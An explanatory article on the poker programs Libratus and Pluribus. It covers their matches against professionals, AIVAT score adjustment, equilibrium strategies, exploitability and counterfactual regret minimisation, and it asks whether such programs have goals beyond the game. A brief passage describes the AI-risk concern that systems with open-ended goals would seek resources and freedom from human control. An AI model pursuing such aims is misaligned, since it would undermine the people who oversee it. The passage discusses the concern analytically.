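# Poker programs that compute equilibrium strategies, and whether they have goals beyond the game

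## The two poker programs and the question about goals

Libratus and Pluribus are programs that play no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Tuomas Sandholm, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, and his doctoral student Noam Brown built both. Libratus beat four leading specialists at the two-player game in January 2017. Pluribus, which the pair developed with Facebook's AI research group, beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019. Programs had already beaten the best humans at checkers, chess and Go, but in those games both players see the whole board. Poker is an imperfect-information game, meaning some of the state, such as the other players' cards, is hidden from each player, and good play includes bluffing.

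Each program computes a strategy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every situation a player can face. Libratus is designed to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Pluribus uses related methods in a setting where they have fewer guarantees. Neither program won by learning its opponents' habits. Pluribus played one fixed strategy against everybody. Libratus did change overnight during its match, but the changes repaired gaps in its own strategy.

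### The game

Two players start each hand of Texas hold'em by putting forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, into the pot, so there is always something to win. The dealer gives every player two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up three shared cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another betting round after each step. In each of the four rounds, players take turns to match the current bet, raise it, or fold, which gives up the hand and any chips they have already put in the pot. If two or more players remain at the end, they show their cards, and the best five-card hand from the seven cards available to each player wins the pot. If everyone else folds sooner, the last player left wins without showing any cards, so a large bet on weak cards can win.

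"No-limit" means that a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips. Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus* describes a two-player version in which each side starts every hand with $20,000 in chips and bets in whole dollars, so a player can have close to 20,000 possible actions at a single turn. Because both sides' chips reset to $20,000 after each hand, winning one hand gives no advantage in the next.

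Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/game, where a "game" is one hand. Poker players more often use big blinds per hundred hands, or bb/100, and 10 mbb/game equals 1 bb/100. Players typically call a win rate of 100 mbb/game immense, according to Kim and Sandholm's *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), a paper on how to measure results like these.

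### The matches against professionals

Carnegie Mellon's earlier program, Claudico, lost to four professionals in 2015 by more than 9 bb/100 over 80,000 hands. Professionals consider that margin huge, yet it was only on the edge of statistical significance (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016, *AIVAT*). For the rematch with Libratus, Sandholm and the players agreed on 120,000 hands.

The rematch took 20 days and 120,000 hands at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou each played Libratus separately at heads-up (two-player) poker. Brown and Sandholm rank all four among the top ten specialists in that game. The players were not risking their own money, so the organisers motivated them with a $200,000 prize pool. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and the organisers divided the remaining $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst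 of the four.

In *Upping the Ante*, the university's announcement of the match, Spice explains that the organisers planned to cancel the luck of the deal by putting the professionals in pairs. Player A in each pair would hold against Libratus the same cards that Libratus held against player B, and vice versa, so any run of good cards the program had against one player would also go to the other player. One member of each pair would play on the casino floor and the other in a separate room.

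Libratus finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. With a $100 big blind, that is 147 mbb/game, the figure Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, with a p-value of 0.0002. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two sides were equally good.) Libratus also beat each of the four professionals individually.

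That p-value holds only if the hands were independent, and they were not quite, because the professionals studied together and changed their play throughout the match while Libratus filled gaps in its strategy at night. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge this and offer the figure to give a rough sense of how much luck was involved. The caveat matters little. A p-value of 0.0002 on a margin of 147 implies a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of about 40 mbb/game, and it would have to be roughly twice that to put the win in doubt.

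Two years later Brown and Sandholm (2019) tested Pluribus in two formats. In one, a single copy of the program played against five professionals at a time. Thirteen professionals, who had each won more than $1 million playing poker professionally, took turns over 12 days and 10,000 hands. Each kept the same alias throughout, so the players could track each opponent's tendencies without knowing who else was taking part. They shared $50,000, each earning between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand depending on performance. Pluribus won 48 mbb/game, with a standard error of 25 and a p-value of 0.028. Brown told Science News, in *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, that this is roughly the rate at which elite professionals hope to beat weaker players.

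The other format put one human at a table with five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias, who holds the record for World Poker Tour titles, and Chris Ferguson, who has won six World Series of Poker events, played 5,000 hands each. Each received $2,000, with another $2,000 offered to whichever of them did better. The copies could not collude against the human, because Pluribus has no information about who its opponents are. Over the 10,000 hands, the program won 32 mbb/game (standard error 15, p = 0.014). It won 40 against Elias (standard error 22, p = 0.033) and 25 against Ferguson (standard error 20, p = 0.107). The Ferguson result misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so the experiment does not show that Pluribus is better than he is. Brown and Sandholm mention luck, skill and Ferguson's habit of folding in difficult, unfamiliar spots as possible reasons for his smaller loss.

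### Taking luck out of the score

Every Pluribus figure above is an adjusted score. Kim and Sandholm report that Pluribus lost chips in the match against five humans, finishing at −70 mbb/game before adjustment, with a standard error of 88. AIVAT, a statistical method that Burch and colleagues developed at the University of Alberta, adjusts that result to +48.

In the heads-up tests that Burch and colleagues ran, the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. The standard error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of hands, so it is 130 mbb/game after 10,000 hands and about 37 after 120,000. An edge of 50 mbb/game would be very good, but it is too small to detect in 10,000 hands. Reducing the error to 25 by play alone would take around 270,000 hands.

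AIVAT starts from a value function, a rough estimate of how much a player can expect to win from any given point in a hand. Whenever something random happens and the analyst knows the probabilities, the method adds a correction to the final score:

correction = (average estimated value over everything that could have happened) − (estimated value after what did happen)

Suppose the program's expected winnings are 3 big blinds just before the river, and the river card raises them to 10. The correction is −7, which cancels the gain from luck. After a bad card, the correction is in the program's favour. Burch and colleagues prove that the corrections average out to zero over many hands, however crude the value function is, because the analyst has the true probabilities. A poor value function removes less noise, but it does not bias the result.

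Besides the cards, luck comes from the program's own random choices. Its strategy might call for a bluff three times in ten, and one of those bluffs might run into a very strong hand. The program's probabilities are recorded, so AIVAT can correct for these choices in the same way. Opponents also cannot see the program's private cards, so they would have acted the same way if it had held different ones. The analyst can therefore average the outcome over all the private cards the program might have had, weighting each pair by how likely the program was to reach that point holding it. In the heads-up tests, AIVAT's corrections cut the standard deviation from about 13 big blinds a hand to about 4, so a tenth of the hands gave the same certainty. Nobody can write down a human player's probabilities, so the Pluribus experiment could not determine how well each of the thirteen professionals had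 done.

Adjusting the score in the Pluribus match reduced the standard error from 88 to 25, about as much as playing twelve times as many hands would. The chip count and the adjusted score are compatible, because with a standard error of 88, a player whose true win rate is +48 will finish 10,000 hands at −70 or worse nearly one time in ten.

AIVAT's weak point is the choice of value function. Kim and Sandholm showed that an analyst who chooses the function after seeing the hands can get almost any answer. They took the published Pluribus hands and fitted a function under which all fourteen players, Pluribus and the thirteen humans, won more than 2,000 mbb/game each, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. They then fitted others under which every player had both certainly won and certainly lost. The analyst must therefore fix the function before seeing the hands.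 Kim and Sandholm state that the original Pluribus results were correct and that they know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, though Sandholm also co-wrote the Pluribus paper. An outsider cannot easily check, because the full calculation needs Pluribus's own action probabilities. Without them, Kim and Sandholm could correct only for the luck of the cards. Their estimates ran from −98 to about 0 mbb/game with standard errors of 74 or more, so they neither confirm nor refute the original results.

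The 10,000 adjusted hands leave the size of Pluribus's edge very uncertain, and on their own they do not quite establish that it had one. The p-value of 0.028 came from a one-tailed test, which checked only whether Pluribus was winning. The more usual two-sided 95% range around 48 mbb/game runs from about −1 to 97. The match against Elias and Ferguson strengthens the case, since it used different hands and gave a similar answer. A program that merely broke even would do at least this well in both formats only about four times in ten thousand (0.028 × 0.014), so it seems fair to conclude that Pluribus was a winning player against these opponents. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who had no part in the work, told Scientific American, in *Humans Fold*, that it had not been clear beforehand that techniques from two-player poker would reach the highest professional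 level with six players. The case for Libratus is stronger because it won by a larger margin over far more hands, and no statistical adjustment was needed to show it.

### Two questions about goals

Win rates measure how well the programs played, but do not show what they were trying to achieve, or whether they were trying to achieve anything. Their makers do describe them as trying. Asked by the public whether Libratus would adapt to a losing run, Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, replied that it was "emotionless" and would "always try to maximize its expected value", meaning its average winnings in chips. Whether such a program has a goal, and what kind of goal, depends on two ideas that are easy to confuse.

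Outcome-steering is when an agent chooses actions because it predicts they will bring about a state of the world it favours, and changes them when its predictions change. For example, a driver heading to the airport is outcome-steering if she takes a back road after hearing that the motorway is closed.

An open-ended goal has no fixed end in time or scope, and more resources or influence would always help achieve it. Someone who wants to be as rich as possible has such a goal, because no sum of money completes it. A driver's goal of reaching the airport ends on arrival, so it is possible to steer skilfully towards an outcome without having an open-ended goal.

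One question is whether computing an equilibrium is a different ability from steering towards outcomes. Before Pluribus acts on the hand it has, it works out how it would play every hand it could be holding. This does not look much like the driver's reasoning, but the calculation is still about which actions lead to more chips. A more practical question is whether the programs, or the methods behind them, went on to do anything outside poker.

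The answers matter to people who worry about advanced AI. Many of them expect the worst danger from systems that pursue open-ended goals, because more money, computing power or freedom from human control would help with almost any such goal. If a program can out-bluff the world's best professionals without having such a goal, then strategic skill alone is weak evidence that a system is dangerous in this way.

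## What an equilibrium strategy is

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The idea is most useful in two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins, the other loses. Heads-up poker is such a game if the casino takes no cut of the pot. In these games, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average against any opponent, as long as the players alternate seats, so Libratus could prepare for four professionals without studying them.

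### The guarantee for two players

Suppose one player has to announce a strategy before the game starts, and the opponent can then choose the best reply. The announcement gives away the probabilities but not the individual random choices. The most the first player can be sure of winning on average is the minimax value of the game, v. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that it makes no difference who announces first:

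v = max_s min_t u(s, t) = min_t max_s u(s, t)

Here u(s, t) is the first player's average winnings when that player uses strategy s and the opponent uses t. In the first expression, the first player commits to s and the opponent replies with the t that minimizes those winnings. In the second, the opponent commits first. An equilibrium strategy guarantees the first player an average of at least v whatever the opponent does, so the guarantee holds even if the strategy is published.

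In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the equilibrium strategy is to choose among the three gestures at random with equal probability. Whatever the opponent throws, the equilibrium player on average wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties a third. The average score is therefore zero, so v is 0.

This strategy never wins on average either, but in more complex games an equilibrium player wins when the opponent makes mistakes. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth gesture that loses to the other three. The equilibrium player would never throw it. An opponent who threw it one round in ten would lose 0.1 points a round on average, because the equilibrium player would win all of those rounds and break even over the rest. Poker offers many chances to make mistakes like this, such as folding a hand that is strong enough to call, and the equilibrium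 player profits from them without having to notice them.

A player who keeps this guarantee may win less than they could against a predictable opponent. Against someone who always throws Rock, the equilibrium player only breaks even on average, while a player who switched to Paper would win every round. Brown and Sandholm note that switching is risky because the opponent can change strategy too.

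AI systems without this guarantee beat top humans at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but humans learned to beat them after more practice. Brown and Sandholm suggest this may be because the systems' training methods do not reliably lead to an equilibrium.

### Exploitability and a nearly solved game

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of the guarantee:

exploitability(s) = v − min_t u(s, t)

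Always throwing Rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always throws Paper wins every round. A strategy that throws Rock half the time, and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because Paper wins half the rounds against it and loses a quarter.

The best-known strategy with almost no exploitability is Cepheus, which Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed for two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes (*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, 2017). That game has about 3 × 10^14 decision points, each a set of states that the player about to act cannot tell apart because they differ only in hidden information, such as the opponent's cards. An opponent who knew the whole strategy and replied perfectly would win only 0.000986 big blinds per game.

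Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved at this level. They imagine the perfect opponent playing 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. With an edge of 1 mbb/game, that opponent would still have roughly a one in twenty chance of finishing behind.

In limit hold'em, the dealer has a calculated advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/game). Even a perfect strategy therefore loses about that much on average from the other seat against a perfect opponent. The advantage cancels out when the players alternate seats.

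Cepheus plays the same strategy against everyone, yet it beat visitors to its website by about 170 mbb/game over more than 3.5 million hands. Many of the visitors were probably weak players, and most did not finish a single 100-hand match. But Bowling and colleagues also took the visitors who had played at least 500 hands, ranked them using half of each person's hands, and measured their results on the other half. Even the top fifth lost 87 mbb/game on those remaining hands.

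### Why the exact frequencies matter

An equilibrium strategy often mixes several actions in the same situation. Those actions must all have the same expected value against an opponent who is also playing the equilibrium. If one had a higher expected value, the player could gain by choosing it more often, and the strategies would not be an equilibrium. Game theorists say the player is indifferent between the actions.

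Against an opponent who chooses Rock, Paper or Scissors with equal probability, every strategy averages zero, including always throwing Rock. Always throwing Rock is a bad strategy only because the opponent could switch to always throwing Paper.

The frequencies can also be surprising. If a win with Rock counts double, the equilibrium is to throw Rock less often than in the ordinary game. Rock and Scissors are each thrown a quarter of the time, and Paper half the time. Against this mix, Rock wins two points in a quarter of the rounds and loses one point in half of them, which averages zero. Paper and Scissors also average zero. The extra Paper removes the opponent's profit from throwing Rock.

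Likewise, if an equilibrium poker strategy bluffs with a certain hand three times in ten, then bluffing and giving up must earn the same on average against an equilibrium opponent. Bluffing twice in ten, or every time, would therefore not change the expected winnings from the hand in progress. The frequency matters because an opponent who knew that the player bluffed too often would call more.

### Two kinds of mistake

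Because of indifference, an equilibrium player profits from some mistakes but not others. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two kinds in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, a paper about testing poker programs against a near-equilibrium opponent. An expected-value mistake is an action that the equilibrium strategy never uses and that loses chips against a perfect opponent, like the fourth gesture that loses to everything. A frequency mistake is playing an action from the equilibrium mix too often or too rarely, which is the only kind of mistake possible in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

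A fixed equilibrium strategy wins chips only when opponents choose actions with a lower expected value than the best available, since all the actions that an equilibrium mixes between earn the same against it. To the extent that Libratus was close to an equilibrium, the 147 mbb/game it won from the professionals came from such mistakes.

A narrow loss to an equilibrium player is therefore weak evidence of how exploitable the loser is. Bowling and colleagues had Cepheus play older limit programs whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. Hyperborean 2009, an earlier University of Alberta program, was exploitable for 441 mbb/game but lost only 19 to Cepheus. The 2008 version was exploitable for 267 and lost 23. An opponent built to attack either program could have won more than ten times as much as Cepheus did.

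### How exploitable the large programs are

No-limit hold'em is too big for a computer to find the worst-case opponent exactly. The computer would have to go through the entire tree of possible hands and bets, and the version researchers use in competitions has more than 10^160 decision points. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore built an opponent that is good at exploiting a program but is not the worst possible one. They call the method local best response.

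The method needs full access to the program's strategy. It first treats every pair of private cards that the program could hold as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the method multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would act that way with it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The result is the program's exact range, meaning the probability of each hand it could hold given its play so far. The method then estimates the average payoff of calling and of various bets, and picks the best, or folds if none beats folding. To keep the calculation short, it assumes that either the program will fold at once or nobody will bet again.

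Local best response plays legal poker, so on average it cannot win more than the worst-case opponent would, and its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. The true figure can be much higher because the method is greedy. A player who always calls is exploitable for about 50 big blinds a hand, but local best response won only 34 when it could bet from the start, because it put in all its chips as soon as it was ahead. It won 49 when Lisý and Bowling allowed it to bet only from the third betting round on.

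Lisý and Bowling tested two University of Alberta programs from 2013 and 2014, along with the programs that came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Each was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/game, while a player who folds every hand loses only 750. The competition results did not reveal this problem, because the top three programs in 2016 finished within 24 mbb/game of one another in their matches. These programs treat similar hands as identical to make the game smaller, and Lisý and Bowling traced most of the losses to that simplification.

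They did not test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, an earlier program from Carnegie Mellon. They expected it to be highly exploitable as well, because its makers had "purified" the strategy to save disk space. Purification replaces a mix of actions with the most likely one, so the makers were deliberately introducing errors in how often the program takes each action.

Local best response failed to exploit DeepStack, a no-limit program that the University of Alberta and its collaborators built around the same time as Libratus. It lost by more than 350 mbb/game under a variety of settings, according to *DeepStack* (2017). This suggests but doesn't prove that DeepStack is hard to exploit. Lisý and Bowling also tried the method on a program that distinguished all hands but considered only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost by 536 mbb/game when limited to those bet sizes, but won by 2,403 mbb/game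 when it could use 56 options.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason for caution. It describes using search and reinforcement learning to train each opponent against one particular agent. In large games, these opponents learned to exploit both strong and weak agents, including one built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games through self-play.

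For Libratus, the match provides indirect evidence of how exploitable the program was. The professionals looked for weaknesses together and still lost heavily. Any weakness they found was too small to let them win, or Libratus's makers repaired it too quickly. The match does not show that Libratus was close to unexploitable, because a program with full access to its probabilities could search for weaknesses far more thoroughly than four people playing against it.

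### Three or more players

The guarantee does not hold in six-player poker. When one player loses chips through bad play in a two-player game, the other player must win them, but with three players they can go to either opponent. The definition of an equilibrium also covers only one player changing strategy at a time, so if two players change together, the third can lose even while playing an equilibrium strategy.

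Players may also choose different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. With three players on a clock face, the equilibria include 12, 4 and 8 o'clock; 1, 5 and 9; and 2, 6 and 10. If Ann plays 12 from the first set, Bob plays 5 from the second and Carol plays 6 from the third, each is playing part of an equilibrium, but Bob and Carol end up side by side. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

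Finding an equilibrium is also much harder. For two-player zero-sum games, there are algorithms that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows only as a power of the size of the game. Nobody knows such an algorithm for two-player games that are not zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game can be made into one by adding a dummy player who absorbs the gains and losses. Brown and Sandholm write that for more than two players, even the best algorithm that is sure to find an equilibrium can handle only a few possible strategies per player.

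The evidence that these problems are hard depends on unproven assumptions. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute one assumption in this area, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but they need other support.

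The main results on the hardness of finding equilibria rest on a different assumption, PPAD ≠ P, as Rubinstein (2017) explains in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria*. These results cover exact equilibria in general two-player games and approximate equilibria in games with many players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though finding it may be hard, and the assumption is that polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve all of them. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not undermine this assumption, because they are only slightly faster than exponential. Rubinstein's own theorem, about approximate equilibria in two-player games, uses a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. The new algorithms do not appear to refute that version either, because it allows for logarithmic factors in the exponent and they save less than that.

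One equilibrium result that did assume the refuted hypothesis concerns finding an approximate equilibrium that is also close to the best available for the players as a group. The proof turns a puzzle with n variables into a game of size about 2^√n, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the game would solve the puzzle far faster than the new algorithms can. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results of this type hold under an older and weaker hypothesis, with a small loss in the exponent. The paper does not discuss equilibria, but the same reasoning seems to apply.

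Even if an equilibrium strategy for six-player poker could be computed quickly, it might do badly against opponents who were following a different equilibrium or none at all. Brown and Sandholm therefore built Pluribus to consistently beat human players in practice, including elite professionals, rather than to find any particular game-theoretic solution.

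## How regret minimisation finds the strategy

Libratus and Pluribus both computed their main strategies with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method in which a program plays against itself and gradually shifts towards the actions that would have won more. The program starts by playing at random and needs the rules of the game, but no records of anyone playing it. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced CFR in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm wrote that every competitive Texas hold'em program of at least the previous six years had used some version of it.

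### Regret matching

The regret for an action is the payoff it would have brought minus the payoff the player got, with the opponent's move unchanged. Suppose a player throws Rock against Paper and loses a point. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1, and Scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. If a player mixes several actions, the regret for each is its payoff minus the average payoff of the mix. The term refers only to this difference in payoffs, and whether reducing it amounts to having a goal is a separate question.

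The cumulative regret for an action, R(a), is the sum of its regrets over all the rounds so far. Regret matching is a rule for turning these totals into the next strategy:

probability of a = max(R(a), 0) / (sum of max(R(b), 0) over all actions b)

The player never chooses actions with negative regret totals, and chooses each of the others with probability proportional to its total. If no total is positive, the player chooses among all the actions with equal probability. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) traces this rule to a 2000 paper by Hart and Mas-Colell.

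Here are two rounds of rock-paper-scissors for a player who uses the rule, against an opponent who throws Rock and then Scissors:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy in round 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Payoff against Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Cumulative regret after round 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Strategy in round 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff against Scissors | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Regret from round 2 alone | 2 | 0 | 1 |
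| Cumulative regret after round 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategy in round 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

In round 1 the even mix earns 0 on average, so the regret for each throw equals its payoff. Only Paper has a positive total, so the player throws it with certainty in round 2. Paper loses to Scissors, so the regret for each throw in that round is its payoff minus −1. The player then adds the regrets from both rounds and, in round 3, throws Rock two times in three and Paper one time in three.

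These strategies change sharply from round to round, and most of them are bad. The round 1 strategy is the exact equilibrium, but only because rock-paper-scissors is so symmetrical. An opponent who knew the rule could have won round 2 for certain. The round 3 strategy has an exploitability of 2/3, because Paper beats it two times in three and never loses to it. The average of the three strategies is Rock 1/3, Paper 5/9 and Scissors 1/9. Its exploitability is 2/9, which is better than in rounds 2 and 3. As both players keep using the rule, the average gets closer to the equilibrium, while the current strategy may never settle. Neller and Lanctot call this the most misunderstood point about CFR.

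### Why the average works

The proof is short. Suppose two players have played T rounds of a zero-sum game, and let s̄ and t̄ be their average strategies. Let w be the first player's average winnings per round, which are also the second player's average losses. The first player's average regret is how much more per round the best single strategy would have earned against the same opponent, which is max_s u(s, t̄) − w. The second player's is w − min_t u(s̄, t). If each is at most some small number ε, then adding them makes w cancel:

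max_s u(s, t̄) − min_t u(s̄, t) ≤ 2ε

The first term is at least v, the minimax value of the game, so the exploitability of s̄ is at most 2ε. The same argument applies to t̄. Zinkevich and colleagues state the theorem that if both players' average regret is below ε, their average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. So any method that drives regret towards zero will find an equilibrium if it plays against itself for long enough. Regret matching drives regret towards zero whatever the opponent plays.

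### From one choice to a whole hand

A poker player makes several choices in a hand, each with different information. In principle, regret matching could treat a complete plan for every situation as one action, but there are far too many plans. Kuhn poker, a standard teaching example, uses a deck of three cards: a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of the two players puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Player 1 can pass or bet a second chip. After a bet, Player 2 folds or calls. After a pass, Player 2 can pass or bet. If both players pass, the higher card wins the pot. If Player 2 bets, Player 1 folds or calls. Each player has six decision points with two actions at each, which makes 2^6 = 64 complete plans, and every further decision point with two actions doubles that number.

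CFR instead keeps separate regrets at each of the 12 decision points, weighted so that they add up properly. The counterfactual value of an action is its average payoff at that decision point, multiplied by the probability that the deal and the other player's choices lead there. CFR records an action's regret as the action's counterfactual value minus the counterfactual value of the current mix.

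Suppose Player 2 holds a Queen and faces a bet while both players still act at random. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, which averages 0. Choosing evenly between folding and calling therefore averages −1/2, so the regret is 1/2 for calling and −1/2 for folding. Player 2 is dealt the Queen one time in three and Player 1 bets half the time, so CFR multiplies these regrets by 1/6 and records 1/12 and −1/12.

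The weight leaves out the player's own earlier choices. If it included them, a player whose current strategy never reached some decision point would record no regret there, and so could not discover that an action there had become worthwhile.

One pass of the algorithm, called an iteration, goes as follows:

1. At every decision point, turn the cumulative regrets into a strategy by regret matching.
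2. Go down the tree of possible hands, working out how likely the deal and each player's choices are to lead to each point.
3. Come back up from the ends of the hands, working out the average payoff of each action.
4. Add each action's weighted regret to its cumulative total, and add the current strategy to a second running total, from which the average strategy will come.

Nebel and Mattmüller's lecture slides *Game Theory 14. Poker* describe steps 2 and 3 as passing probabilities down and payoffs up. The average in step 4 weights each iteration by the probability that the player's own choices lead to the point, so an iteration in which the player would never have got there does not affect the average.

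Player 1's opening move with the Jack shows how the totals change. On the first iteration, betting averages −0.5 chips, since a random opponent folds half the time. Passing averages −1.25, since Player 1 sometimes goes on to call a bet with the worst card. Player 1 therefore always bets the Jack on the second iteration. But by then Player 2 always calls with a Queen or a King, so the bet loses 2 chips, whereas passing and then folding would have lost only 1. Leaving out the weight of 1/3, which is the same for both actions, the cumulative regrets are now 0.375 for betting and 0.625 for passing, so Player 1 bets the Jack 3/8 of the time on the third iteration. In the game's exact equilibria this frequency is between 0 and 1/3, so the bluffing rate is already close to that range after two iterations.

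Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's regret over the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points. Reducing each one separately is therefore enough. With regret matching everywhere, the average regret after T iterations is at most

Δ × N × √A / √T

where Δ is the gap between the best and worst possible payoffs, N is the number of the player's decision points, and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving this bound takes four times as many iterations. For games the size of poker, the general bound is too loose to show how good a strategy is after a realistic number of iterations, so researchers measure exploitability directly where they can.

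### What remains true with six players

The proof that the average strategies approach an equilibrium requires that there are only two players and that each wins what the other loses. With two opponents, a player's regret depends on the combination of strategies they used on each iteration. Those strategies may have changed together, and averaging each opponent's strategy separately loses that pattern. A strategy that did well against the ones the opponents used can therefore do badly against their averages.

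Brown and Sandholm list two guarantees that still hold. First, in any finite game, cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of iterations, so in the long run the strategies used during training earn at least as much on average as the best single fixed strategy would have earned against the same opponents. Second, CFR eliminates any action that is worse than another action no matter what the other players do, and then any action that becomes worse in this way once the earlier ones are removed.

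Both guarantees are fairly weak. The "same opponents" are copies of the program, so the first guarantee does not cover play against people. The second is of limited use because few interesting poker decisions involve an action that is worse against every possible opponent. The matches and the results of training are better evidence. Early in training, for example, Pluribus often "limped", which means calling the big blind instead of raising or folding. It gradually stopped doing this in every seat except the small blind, as conventional advice recommends, though it had not trained on any human games.

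### Making it fast enough

No computer could run the four steps above on all of no-limit hold'em. Even after Libratus grouped similar hands and bets together, its simplified game had about 10^12 decision points. Both programs used Monte Carlo CFR, which examines a random sample of the game tree on each iteration.

Brown and Sandholm describe the version in Libratus. For each simulated hand, the algorithm picks one player to update. On that player's turns, it tries every action and follows each one to the end of the hand. On the opponent's turns, it draws one action at random from the opponent's current strategy. Working back from the end of the hand, it adds to each action's regret the difference between that action's payoff and the average payoff of the player's current strategy. The players then swap roles for the next hand. The algorithm doesn't need to multiply by the counterfactual weight,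 because it already samples the deals and the opponent's actions according to their probabilities.

A single sample is noisy, but the errors average out, and each iteration takes far less computation. Zinkevich and colleagues sampled only the cards, in a simplified version of limit hold'em with 1.65 × 10^12 states. Each iteration visited 18,496 of them, and one processor core could do about 750 iterations a second. After 200 million iterations, the algorithm had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet the strategy was exploitable for less than 13 mbb/game. After two billion iterations, which took under 14 days on four processors, its exploitability was 2.2 mbb/game, measured within the simplified game rather than the full one.

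Another problem is that play is poor in the first iterations. Both players act at random, and the regrets from those hands stay in the totals. In ordinary CFR, the first iteration makes up 1/T of the total after T iterations. Pluribus used Linear CFR, which Brown and Sandholm introduced in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018). Linear CFR multiplies the regrets from each iteration t by t, so the first iteration's share falls to 2/(T(T + 1)). After 1,000 iterations, that is about one part in 500,000 instead of one in 1,000.

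A good action might have a regret of −1,000 from the first iteration, because the opponent happened to be playing absurdly, and a regret of +1 from every later one. Ordinary CFR would take about 1,000 iterations to use that action again, while Linear CFR would take 45. Pluribus applied Linear CFR's weighting only early in training, because later the extra multiplications took more time than the weighting saved.

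Both programs also spent less time on bad actions. If an action has a very negative cumulative regret, exploring everything that might follow it is mostly wasted effort. Libratus skipped such actions at random, which made the computation about three times as fast. Pluribus skipped them on 95% of iterations and checked them on the rest, since an action that is bad against the opponents' current strategies may become good when those strategies change.

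### What it cost and what came out

Pluribus's blueprint, its strategy for the whole simplified game, took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours (one core hour is one processor core running for an hour). Brown and Sandholm estimated that this would cost about $144 at the cloud-computing rates of the time. "I don't think anybody thought it would be that cheap," Brown told the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, whose computer ran both Pluribus and Libratus. Libratus used around 15 million core hours over two months to develop its strategies, according to the center's *Life Isn't Chess—Times Six*.

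Those two figures differ by a factor of about 1,200, but they do not cover the same work. Brown and Sandholm's breakdown for Libratus adds up to about 25 million core hours. Experiments and evaluation took 13 million, and computing finer strategies during play and improving the blueprint during the match took about 3 million each. Simplifying the game and computing the original blueprint took about 6 million. That work is the most comparable to Pluribus's 12,400 core hours, and it still took almost 500 times as many. At Pluribus's price per core hour, it would have cost roughly $70,000.

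Better algorithms explain only part of the difference. Brown and Sandholm kept Pluribus's blueprint small so that a compressed copy would fit in 128 GB of memory during play. They note that a larger one would have played better. Pluribus could use a coarse blueprint because it searched for better strategies during the hand.

The blueprint is a table that lists the available actions at each decision point in the simplified game, with a probability for each action. For Kuhn poker, it would have 12 rows of two numbers. During training, the computer also stores the cumulative regrets, and the whole computation for Pluribus needed just under 512 GB of memory. To act from the blueprint, the program finds the row for its situation and draws a random number to choose an action according to the listed probabilities. These probabilities do not depend on who the opponent is. Neither program uses a neural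 network, unlike DeepStack, which uses one to estimate how much each hand is worth partway through the game.

### Newer versions, and a simpler rival

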